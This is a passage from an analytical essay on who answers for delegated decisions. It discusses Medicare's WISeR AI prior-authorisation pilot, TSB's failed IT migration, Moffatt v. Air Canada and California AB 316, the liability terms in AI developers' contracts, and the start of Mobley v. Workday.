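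A fixed fee for each decision would avoid the problem. CMS could then deduct money for both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, which it would have to find by auditing random samples.

### CMS as overseer

The public knows how CMS supervised the firms largely because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the agency for the records in March 2026. In October the group released more than 800 pages, including letters that CMS sent to four of the six firms between January and March (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports what was in the letters.

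On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the firm had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others and had little time to prepare. It described the faults as technical, denied that they had affected its clinical reviews, and said it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February.

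Innovaccer was supposed to open its online portal on 5 January. CMS gave the firm another month. When the portal still wasn't working, CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payment if Innovaccer missed the plan's deadlines. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the firm was following the pilot's guidance. The release contains no written reply from either firm.

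CMS noticed these problems early and pressed the firms to fix them. Most were administrative, and Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Still, a decision letter has to explain why a request was refused and how to challenge the refusal, so a doctor who receives a blank one doesn't know what to correct. The 120 days for resubmitting start at the decision, so a firm that decides promptly but posts the letter late could leave the doctor less time. The letter to Virtix is more worrying because it concerns the refusals themselves.

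An earlier release, in September, had contained about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) concludes from them that WISeR caused "widespread delays and denials of care". Cohen works for the group suing CMS. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports two figures from the records that became widely known, 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. These figures confirm that the firms refused thousands of requests and that at least one wait went far beyond three days. Judging whether the firms refuse too much would require the total number of requests and an independent review of the refusals.

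In April, Washington State's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that the hospitals had previously completed in about two. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income when a firm refuses a procedure, but the delay they reported is large. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

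Some faults arise when firms pass information to each other. After a treatment is approved, the doctor must quote a tracking number to get the bill paid. The claims contractor generates the number and sends it to the review firm, which passes it to the doctor. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some doctors in Arizona got approval from Zyter and then had their bills refused because of a billing mismatch. It attributes some of the pilot's delays to technical problems like this rather than to the AI. The effect on patients and doctors is much the same either way, and they can't tell from a rejected bill which firm made the mistake.

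### Who makes the decision?

CMS says WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage policy. The firms must apply the same national and regional coverage rules as the claims contractors, and patients keep the same right to appeal a rejected bill.

The pilot began with a notice, CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), which the agency did not submit to Congress. Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office whether CMS should have submitted it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress can use a special procedure to overturn it. CMS's parent department replied that the notice was only guidance, and that a voluntary pilot with no new coverage criteria did not alter anyone's rights.

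GAO rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026, finding that only the review firms had volunteered, not the doctors. On coverage, GAO looked at who applies the criteria. The claims contractors still formally accept or reject each bill, but they have to follow the review firm's decision, so GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the firms. It relied partly on a 1982 case in which the health department had made certain home care agencies claim payment through outside contractors instead of directly from the department. An appeals court held that this change substantially affected the agencies' rights.

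GAO added that the new decision-makers use different technology and have a different financial interest, and that either could change the result. It didn't investigate whether this had happened, and said the practical effects were still unclear.

GAO can be right that the change matters even if CMS is right that the rules are the same, because coverage rules leave room for judgement. Suppose a rule covers an injection only if other treatment has failed, and the patient's notes record six weeks of physiotherapy with slight improvement. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether that counts as failure. In the earlier example, a WISeR firm would earn $950 if its reviewer refused the request and nothing if the reviewer approved it.

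The decision did not stop the pilot, so opponents turned to Congress. On 9 June the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee voted to end it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The committee's spending bill would have barred federal money for WISeR. On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

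Hanson reports that the House spending bill then stalled and that Congress passed a temporary funding law, under which the pilot continued. That law expires on 11 December 2026. WISeR was still running in early December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to halt it. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

### Where a refused patient can turn

Suppose a firm wrongly refuses to approve a retired man's $4,000 back procedure. He receives a copy of the decision letter, but only his doctor can resubmit the request or ask to discuss it with one of the firm's clinicians. If the doctor is too busy to do either, the man can't make the firm review the request again.

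He can write to CMS's helpdesk for the pilot, but CMS doesn't describe it as a place to get a refusal overturned, and it advises patients with questions about a decision to ask their doctor. If enough people complain, CMS may notice a pattern, as it did with Virtix. That could improve decisions for later patients without changing his.

The patient's only formal remedy is an appeal, but he can't appeal yet because, under Medicare's rules, the firm's refusal is not a decision about payment. He first has to have the procedure, and before treating him the doctor has to warn him in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. The doctor then sends the bill, and the claims contractor rejects it because of the firm's refusal. After that, he or the doctor can appeal.

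A patient with savings might take that risk, but one without savings will probably go without the procedure. Without a bill, nobody can appeal, and the firm keeps its $950. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, a patient can appeal a refusal before treatment. A successful WISeR appeal gets the bill paid but does not compensate the patient for months of pain.

The firms therefore answer to CMS, which can audit them, withhold their pay or remove them, but they hardly answer to the patients whose requests they refuse. CMS could change this by letting patients appeal a refusal immediately to a reviewer with no share in the savings. More wrongful refusals would then be overturned, and the firms would earn less from them.

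## TSB's failed IT migration: a bank, its supplier and a named executive

Medicare's rules make organisations answer for work they give to others. British financial regulators do the same with banks, and they also hold individual executives to account. After a computer failure at the retail bank TSB in 2018, they penalised both the bank and an executive. The failure did not involve AI, but the chain of firms was similar. TSB's role was like a deployer's, and its supplier, Sabis, which used 85 subcontractors, was like an integrator.

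Two regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how banks treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are safe and sound. Each explained its decision about the bank in a *Final Notice* (2022). The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) deals with TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca.

### The move to a new system

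TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own banking platform. Sabis, Sabadell's IT business, was to build and run the British version. Sabis had never managed services from a large number of British subcontractors. It used 85 subcontractors for the TSB work and was responsible to TSB for what they did, but TSB had no contract with any of them.

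The planners worked backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017. TSB saw that it would miss this date and, before finishing a new plan, announced that it would migrate in early 2018 instead. Testing ran late again, and tests that should have run one after another ran at the same time. A few services, including the mobile app and cash machines, moved early and kept having faults.

TSB moved the rest over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, with practically no way to go back. The data arrived intact, but many customers couldn't reach their accounts. On the Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of payments attempted there failed. People who rang the bank waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. All 550 branches had problems, and several hundred customers could see information they should not have been able to see. TSB did not return to normal until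 10 December.

By April 2019 the bank had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32,705,762 in redress, or about £145 per complaint. More than two-thirds of the money was for distress and inconvenience.

The migration failed partly because TSB skipped a test of its two data centres working together. The new platform ran in both centres at once so that customers would still have a service if one failed. Shortly before the move, Sabis proposed testing the digital services in only one centre, and TSB's IT staff informally agreed, reasoning that a system that coped with half its capacity would easily cope with all of it. But testing one centre could not reveal mistakes in how the two were set up to work together, and such mistakes later shut customers out. The FCA thinks the original test would probably have found them.

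### What the bank relied on

TSB had earlier warnings about Sabis. In October 2017 the bank's chief risk officer told the board that TSB still did not understand the risks it faced from Sabis and the subcontractors. In February 2018 Sabis had not finished its system for managing suppliers, and asked TSB to lend it an experienced employee. TSB later judged that Sabis had done enough to go ahead and could finish the rest afterwards.

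On 4 April, Sabis asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when Sabis wrote to Abarca that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern", although some tests were unfinished. The fourth reply came on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a separate copy of Lloyds' system. All but one of these assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

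The board's papers did not include the letter. The directors instead received a 972-page memo, in which Abarca wrote one paragraph about Sabis. He repeated Sabis's assurance and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The FCA remarks that only a Sabis employee could have vouched for what Sabis had done.

### The bank's responsibility and the executive's

The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. TSB also compensated the customers. The regulators did not penalise Sabis in these notices, and Sabis was accountable to TSB under the contracts between the two companies.

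Under the outsourcing rules, a bank keeps all its duties to the regulators when it hires someone else to do the work. The PRA applies the rules even when the supplier belongs to the same group as the bank, as Sabis did. It also expects the bank's oversight in practice to "live up to the intent of the contract".

This resembles the non-delegable duty in the swimming case, except that the regulators fined TSB for its own lack of care in planning the move, testing the platform and supervising Sabis. Essex could be liable for a contractor's negligence even if the council itself had done nothing wrong. A bank that had planned, tested and supervised well but still suffered an outage would have had a much better defence than TSB did.

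The second device is the Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016. A bank has to record which senior executive is responsible for each part of its business, and that executive must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that this part follows the regulators' rules. Abarca's responsibilities included TSB's technology, the migration and the relationship with the supplier, Sabis. He had run Sabis's Spanish company before he joined TSB.

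The PRA set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of a year's income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules deliberately.

### What reasonable steps required

The PRA's criticisms of Abarca give a fairly concrete picture of what an executive has to do about a supplier:

| What happened | What the PRA expected |
|---|---|
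| The services that moved early kept having faults | A formal reassessment of whether Sabis could deliver the rest |
| Sabis passed on its subcontractors' assurances | Checks on how well Sabis tested, monitored and controlled the subcontractors |
| Sabis predicted that the unfinished tests would go well | Further confirmation, based on completed work, before the board decided |
| The subcontractors' contracts met the outsourcing rules | Evidence about their work as well as their contracts |

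Abarca did not have to do all this himself, since his team could have obtained the assurances, and he did not have to guarantee that the move would succeed. The PRA decided that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job.

It is less clear how much difference these steps would have made. Sabis finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, the day before the board's decision, so a new letter might have been as reassuring as the old one. The skipped data-centre test was more directly connected to the outage, but the PRA did not list it among Abarca's failings, and only the bank was penalised for it.

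### Paperwork and scapegoats

One objection to personal liability is that executives will protect themselves by collecting documents. TSB had the 972-page memo, more than 40 reports from consultants and a signed statement of readiness from each senior executive. The statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about Sabis. The board learned little from these documents about whether Sabis was ready.

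The PRA fined Abarca for relying on a letter from the supplier without investigating further. Executives should conclude from the decision that written assurances are a poor defence unless someone has checked them.

The other objection is that the regime produces scapegoats. It may seem unfair to fine one person for a failure to which so many contributed. Abarca shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, and the FCA found that the board had apparently not challenged the timetable or Sabis's readiness enough. Abarca had also played a key part in postponing the original date.

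The regulators held the bank responsible as well as the executive, and TSB's combined fine of £48.65 million was nearly 600 times his. The bank had also written down his responsibilities long before anything went wrong, which makes it harder to pick a scapegoat afterwards. The risk of scapegoating would be greater if a bank could make an executive responsible for a supplier without giving them the staff, information or authority to supervise it.

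### When the supplier sells an AI model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide which customers behind on a loan should be offered a payment holiday. The bank can't inspect the model, and the developer refuses to negotiate its standard terms. The executive in charge could still take several of the steps that the PRA expected at TSB.

Before launch, staff could run the tool on 1,000 past cases and compare its choices with those of experienced employees. The test should use the same settings and kinds of records as in real use, since TSB missed a fault by testing only one of its two data centres. Staff could then repeat the test every week, which might reveal changes to the model that the developer had not announced. The bank could also keep enough trained staff to take the work back if necessary.

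Other steps depend on the developer. TSB's contract with Sabis required design documents, but the bank agreed to do without them. A bank that buys a standard AI service may have no right to comparable documents, and it can't check how the developer tested the model or chose the training data. The PRA expects banks to consider whether extensive outsourcing could compromise their ability to oversee the work. By that reasoning, an executive who can't get enough assurance about a model should not use it for important decisions, though this will be hard if competitors already do.

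British financial regulation explicitly makes individuals responsible for foreseeing and controlling risks, which assumes that they can. Reed and colleagues doubt that this assumption will hold for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own. Regulators might treat an agent as another member of staff, since a bank already answers for its employees. But Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees, and they warn that an agent's explanation of a decision may have no connection with how it made it.

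An executive can't foresee each mistake an AI system will make. In the loan example, though, she can expect some mistakes and have staff check a random sample of decisions every day. The PRA judged Abarca on how he supervised Sabis, so the same approach could work for AI as long as the bank can observe the results and stop the system in time.

Reed and colleagues also think that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after the migration, and a bank could replace an AI model several times in that period.

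### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes a gradual change in people's role. At first they use AI as a tool. Later it recommends actions or prepares them for approval, and eventually it acts continuously within agreed limits while a person watches the results.

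Mills finds that the Senior Managers regime works well while people remain in control. Accountability becomes harder to trace as they delegate more, especially if models change over time and banks depend on outside developers. Reed and colleagues quote Mills's warning that when AI shapes a decision, the regulator may struggle to work out who was responsible for it in practice.

None of the firms that took part in the Mills Review argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. Mills agrees that the model still applies but wants the FCA to explain how it works when AI acts more independently. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year. The most useful examples would show what counts as reasonable steps when a supplier won't disclose information. The TSB case offers little help with that,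 because TSB could have demanded much more from Sabis than it did.

### Supervising the suppliers directly

A regulator may be able to get information that no single bank could. It also has a reason to look at suppliers that many banks share. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) cites a major cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms at once.

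The UK's critical third parties regime came into force on 1 January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee them. The regulators can demand information from these suppliers and make rules for them. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026), they can also require suppliers to rehearse disruptions, report incidents and undergo reviews by outside experts.

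HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated these companies as cloud and technology providers. It did not designate OpenAI, Anthropic or any other specialist AI developer.

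Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked in January for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. It welcomed the first four designations, but Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee thought the government might also need to consider specific AI firms. The government could do this without a new law because, as Mills notes, the regime can cover providers of any technology if they meet the criteria.

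Designating a developer would solve only part of the bank's problem, because the regime is mainly meant to keep essential services running. A model that never goes offline could still lead a bank to refuse payment holidays to customers who should get them. If many banks used it, they might all make the same mistake. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for wider powers, since the present ones cover only systemic issues. Smaller suppliers would probably remain outside the regime, because a firm like Sabis, whose failure mainly affects one bank, is unlikely to be critical to the whole financial system.

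The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) similarly leaves financial firms responsible for the IT services they buy, while European supervisors oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, consisted mainly of cloud, telecoms, data and IT-services companies and included no specialist AI developer. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the British process for choosing suppliers as more flexible, partly because its deadlines are only indicative.

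The Treasury states that financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, even when regulators supervise those suppliers directly. If a designated developer's model failed, the regulators could therefore question the developer about its service and the bank's executive about the decision to rely on it.

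## Air Canada's chatbot and the contracts behind such systems

Regulators can question a bank's suppliers, but a customer who gets bad advice from a company's chatbot usually knows only the company. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided the best-known case of this kind, a dispute over the price of two plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept applications after the trip.

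Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for flights there and back and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

### The tribunal's decision

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

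Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Press reports later attributed the wording about a separate legal entity to the airline, but it is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

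Moffatt won $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (Two $10 slips in adding up the fares made the damages $20 too low.)

The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada also tried to rely on its ticket conditions but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether better wording could have protected the airline.

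No software supplier was a party to the case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not mention who built it. If an outside vendor built it, the airline could have tried to recover the $812.02 from that vendor, but the legal fees for even one letter might have exceeded that amount.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers the developer, the integrator and the deployer. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

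The law was largely a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. It cited Air Canada's as an attempt. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature then amended the bill to preserve all other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and others' share of the blame.

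Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dessert is safe, and she has a severe reaction. The hotel can't defend itself by arguing that the chatbot made up the answer on its own. It can still argue that a waiter warned her and she ate the dessert anyway, that no careful hotel would have foreseen such an answer, or that its software vendor was mostly to blame. The guest still has to prove her case.

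A hotel barred from arguing "the AI did it" could use the foreseeability defence to make a similar argument, that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. It would then face questions about what it tested, what its vendor told it and whether earlier guests had complained. It would also find it difficult to call a false answer unforeseeable when the developer's contract includes a warning that answers may be false.

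### What the developers' terms provide

The terms on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models are broadly similar:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | The customer is solely responsible for their use and for checking their accuracy | The customer must judge whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them | The customer is warned that they may be inaccurate and are not designed to meet its legal duties |
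| What the developer's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| General cap on liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for 12 months or $25,000, whichever is greater |
| High-risk uses | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment; the customer is responsible for what agents do | Additional requirements in the usage policy | No use of AI agents for high-risk activities |

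The entries come from documents of different dates. The wording on responsibility for outputs is from OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. A newer agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the cap and the intellectual property indemnity, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The entries on high-risk uses reflect OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026.

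Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The figures for Google's cap also come from ConductAtlas. The warning about outputs comes from an older version of Google's terms for its office software, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

Under these indemnities, the developer may have to pay if a novelist sues a business because the model reproduced her book, but not if a guest sues because the model gave wrong information about nuts. Google Cloud promises to cover claims about its training data and the model's output, but Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes exceptions, for example for customers who switch off the provider's filters.

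Integrators in particular may have less protection than they expect, because their work involves combining models with other software. OpenAI doesn't cover outputs that someone has modified or used in combination with other companies' products, and Anthropic has a similar exception for claims that arise from such combinations.

Customers also agree to cover some claims against the developers. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could require a customer to cover third-party claims relating to the customer's application, and the cap did not apply to this indemnity. Anthropic's equivalent, which is also uncapped, is narrower and covers claims related to the data a customer puts in or to uses that break Anthropic's rules.

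In October 2026, Google extended its existing restrictions on high-risk uses to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. OpenAI lets customers use agents for consequential tasks but makes the customers responsible for setting limits, reviewing what the agents do and checking any payments they make. It tells customers using its healthcare version of ChatGPT not to rely primarily or solely on the output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital that ignored this warning would have a weaker claim against OpenAI, and the patient's lawyers could use the warning as evidence that the hospital was careless.

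Courts have rarely tested terms like these. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who works on AI, describes one set of changes by OpenAI as "just a shift in liability" and is unsure whether it would be enough. Courts may also see few disputes between developers and their business customers, because both OpenAI and Anthropic send these to private arbitration. An arbitrator could find a model at fault without other customers ever hearing about it.

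### A $3 million judgment

Suppose the hotel guest suffers a brain injury and a court orders the hotel to pay her $3 million. The hotel pays its vendor $120,000 a year for the chatbot, and the vendor pays the developer $40,000 a year for the model. Each contract caps liability at 12 months' fees.

The vendor never tested the chatbot on questions about allergies, so the hotel claims against it and recovers the maximum, $120,000. The vendor then claims against the developer, whose latest update made the model worse at reading ingredient lists, and recovers at most $40,000. The hotel is left with $2,880,000, or 96% of the loss, although the other two firms made the mistakes.

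Even this may be optimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude indirect and consequential losses, and an arbitrator might put money owed to an injured guest in that category. The vendor also needs a legal basis for its claim, which is hard to find when the developer sells the service "as is". But OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement that the service would broadly match its documentation, and did not cap liability for gross negligence. The vendor might therefore recover more if the developer had known about the fault and hidden it.

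The guest could instead sue the developer. She never agreed to its terms, so the cap doesn't limit her claim. But if she won, and the vendor had agreed to an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the developer could demand the full $3 million from the vendor.

| | Hotel bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest sues hotel; both claims succeed up to the cap | $2,880,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
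| Guest sues hotel; her damages count as indirect loss | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Guest sues developer; vendor pays the indemnity in full | $0 | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Guest sues developer; vendor has only $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |

The table leaves out legal costs and any claim the vendor might have against the hotel. The developer bears a large loss only in the last case, because the vendor can't pay. A developer that relies on indemnities from small customers therefore risks bearing losses that its contracts assign to them.

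### Whose instructions the model follows

Developers also divide control inside the product. They train a model to give some people's instructions priority over others', and OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they aim for, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. In both, the company that trained the model comes first, the business that builds on it second and the user third. (The Model Spec calls the business the "developer", which here would be the integrator.)

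The hotel's vendor could tell the chatbot to discuss only rooms and menus, so it would politely refuse to help a guest with her tax return. The company's own rules take priority over the vendor's instructions, so the vendor couldn't tell the chatbot to help guests build weapons. Within those limits, the vendor decides most of what the chatbot does for guests.

The contracts give business customers responsibility along with this control. Anthropic's customers and their users must follow its usage policy, and customers must cooperate if Anthropic reasonably asks how they are using the service. Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks the rules. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made the customer responsible for everything people did through its application. OpenAI's usage policies also make clear that its tools are no substitute for professional medical or legal advice, and Baker Donelson's *OpenAI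 Updates Usage Policies* notes that this applies to business accounts too.

But training a model to follow instructions does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the vendor had written, "Never tell a guest that a dish is free of nuts. Refer her to the kitchen." If the model ignored this, the vendor would have used its control properly and the model would have failed. Under the standard terms, the customer would still be responsible for the output, just as if the vendor had forgotten to write the instruction. The difference could matter more in court, where the hotel or the vendor could use the saved instruction as evidence that the developer was at fault, as AB 316 allows.

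### What vendors and insurers cover

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a contract analysis company. Stanford University's CodeX centre published them in March 2025. Among the AI vendors in TermScout's data, 88% capped their own liability, and only 33% offered an indemnity against intellectual property claims. The big developers are therefore more generous with these indemnities than most vendors. A hotel that buys from a vendor may have no such protection even if the vendor gets it from the developer. The 88% figure is less informative because it includes caps of any size, whether $10,000 or $10 million.

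A business could insure itself against the losses that its suppliers don't cover, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, and a narrower one removes only the cover for such wrongs. For policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that goes further and applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

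If the hotel's policy has the broad Verisk exclusion, the hotel probably has to pay the $2,880,000 itself. Without the exclusion, an ordinary liability policy might pay most of it. Since insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, two hotels with the same chatbot could have very different cover, and either might discover this only after an accident. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI, such as Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

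### Should contracts decide who pays?

The main argument for letting firms divide the loss by contract is that they can price it. If a hotel has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $3 million judgment, its expected loss is $3,000 a year. The developer could accept that risk for a higher fee, or the hotel could keep it and pay less. A company that uses the same model to write crossword clues has almost no such risk and would rather not pay for the hotel's. The developer can't easily tell these customers apart, but each customer knows how it uses the model. A low cap with a low price may therefore suit most of them, and those with more at stake can buy insurance or negotiate.

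The intellectual property indemnities are some evidence that this works. Customers worried about copyright, and the developers, who knew much more about the training data, took on much of the risk without a law forcing them to. They have not made a similar offer for harm from false answers, which depends more on what the customer does with the model. But some of that harm comes from faults that only the developer can find or fix.

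Prices can only reflect risks that the parties know about. The vendor couldn't have priced the fault in reading ingredients, because the developer made that update after they signed the contract. Small customers also can't bargain, as Cobbe and colleagues point out. Anthropic will accept changes to its terms if both sides sign them, but it is unlikely to negotiate with a vendor that spends $40,000 a year. It can also change the standard terms itself with 30 days' notice. (EU law restricts some of the terms that a stronger party can impose.)

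Caps also weaken the developer's reason to fix faults. Suppose a fault leads to ten such judgments a year, $30 million in all, and would cost $1 million to fix. If every claim reaches the developer through a vendor like this one, the developer owes at most $400,000, so it saves money by not fixing the fault. It might still do so to avoid bad publicity or keep its customers, but customers can leave over the fault only if they learn that the model was the cause.

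Like the hip patient, the guest had no part in these deals. This matters little to her as long as the hotel can pay, and contracts are a reasonable way for the three firms to divide the cost. But a small hotel with $200,000 in assets and an AI exclusion in its insurance policy would go bankrupt and leave her with less than a tenth of her damages. Lawmakers could require businesses to insure against serious harm from AI, as they require drivers to insure their cars, though insurers would have to be willing to sell the cover. Without such insurance, she has to pursue the vendor or the developer and persuade a court that a firm she never dealt with owes her compensation.

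## Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a California company that sells employers a platform for collecting and screening job applications. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the platform and been rejected every time.

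*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts Mobley's allegations. He applied to one company at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that nobody had read his application. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and gives 1995 as his graduation year, so software could infer his probable race and age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them.

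### Why he sued the vendor

Each employer saw only its own rejection of Mobley, and a single rejection is weak evidence of discrimination. His surviving claims are for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. He doesn't have to prove intent, but he must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity.

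Suppose a tool recommends 36% of applicants under 40 and 28% of equally qualified applicants over 40. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would see about 18 younger people recommended and 14 older ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across 200 such employers, the totals would be 3,600 and 2,800, which chance could not plausibly explain. The vendor is the only firm with access to all 200 employers' records, and it could fix the tool for all of them at once.

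Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it may seem. Columbus' BIN 1230, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But some jobs are much harder to get. If the chance of an offer is 2% each time, about 13% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get no offers, even if nobody discriminates.

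### The delegated-function test

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one problem was that Mobley had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. He added more detail, and on 12 July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead.

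The federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, while Workday screened people who had already applied. Mobley had found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn and came across Workday's platform only after deciding to apply.

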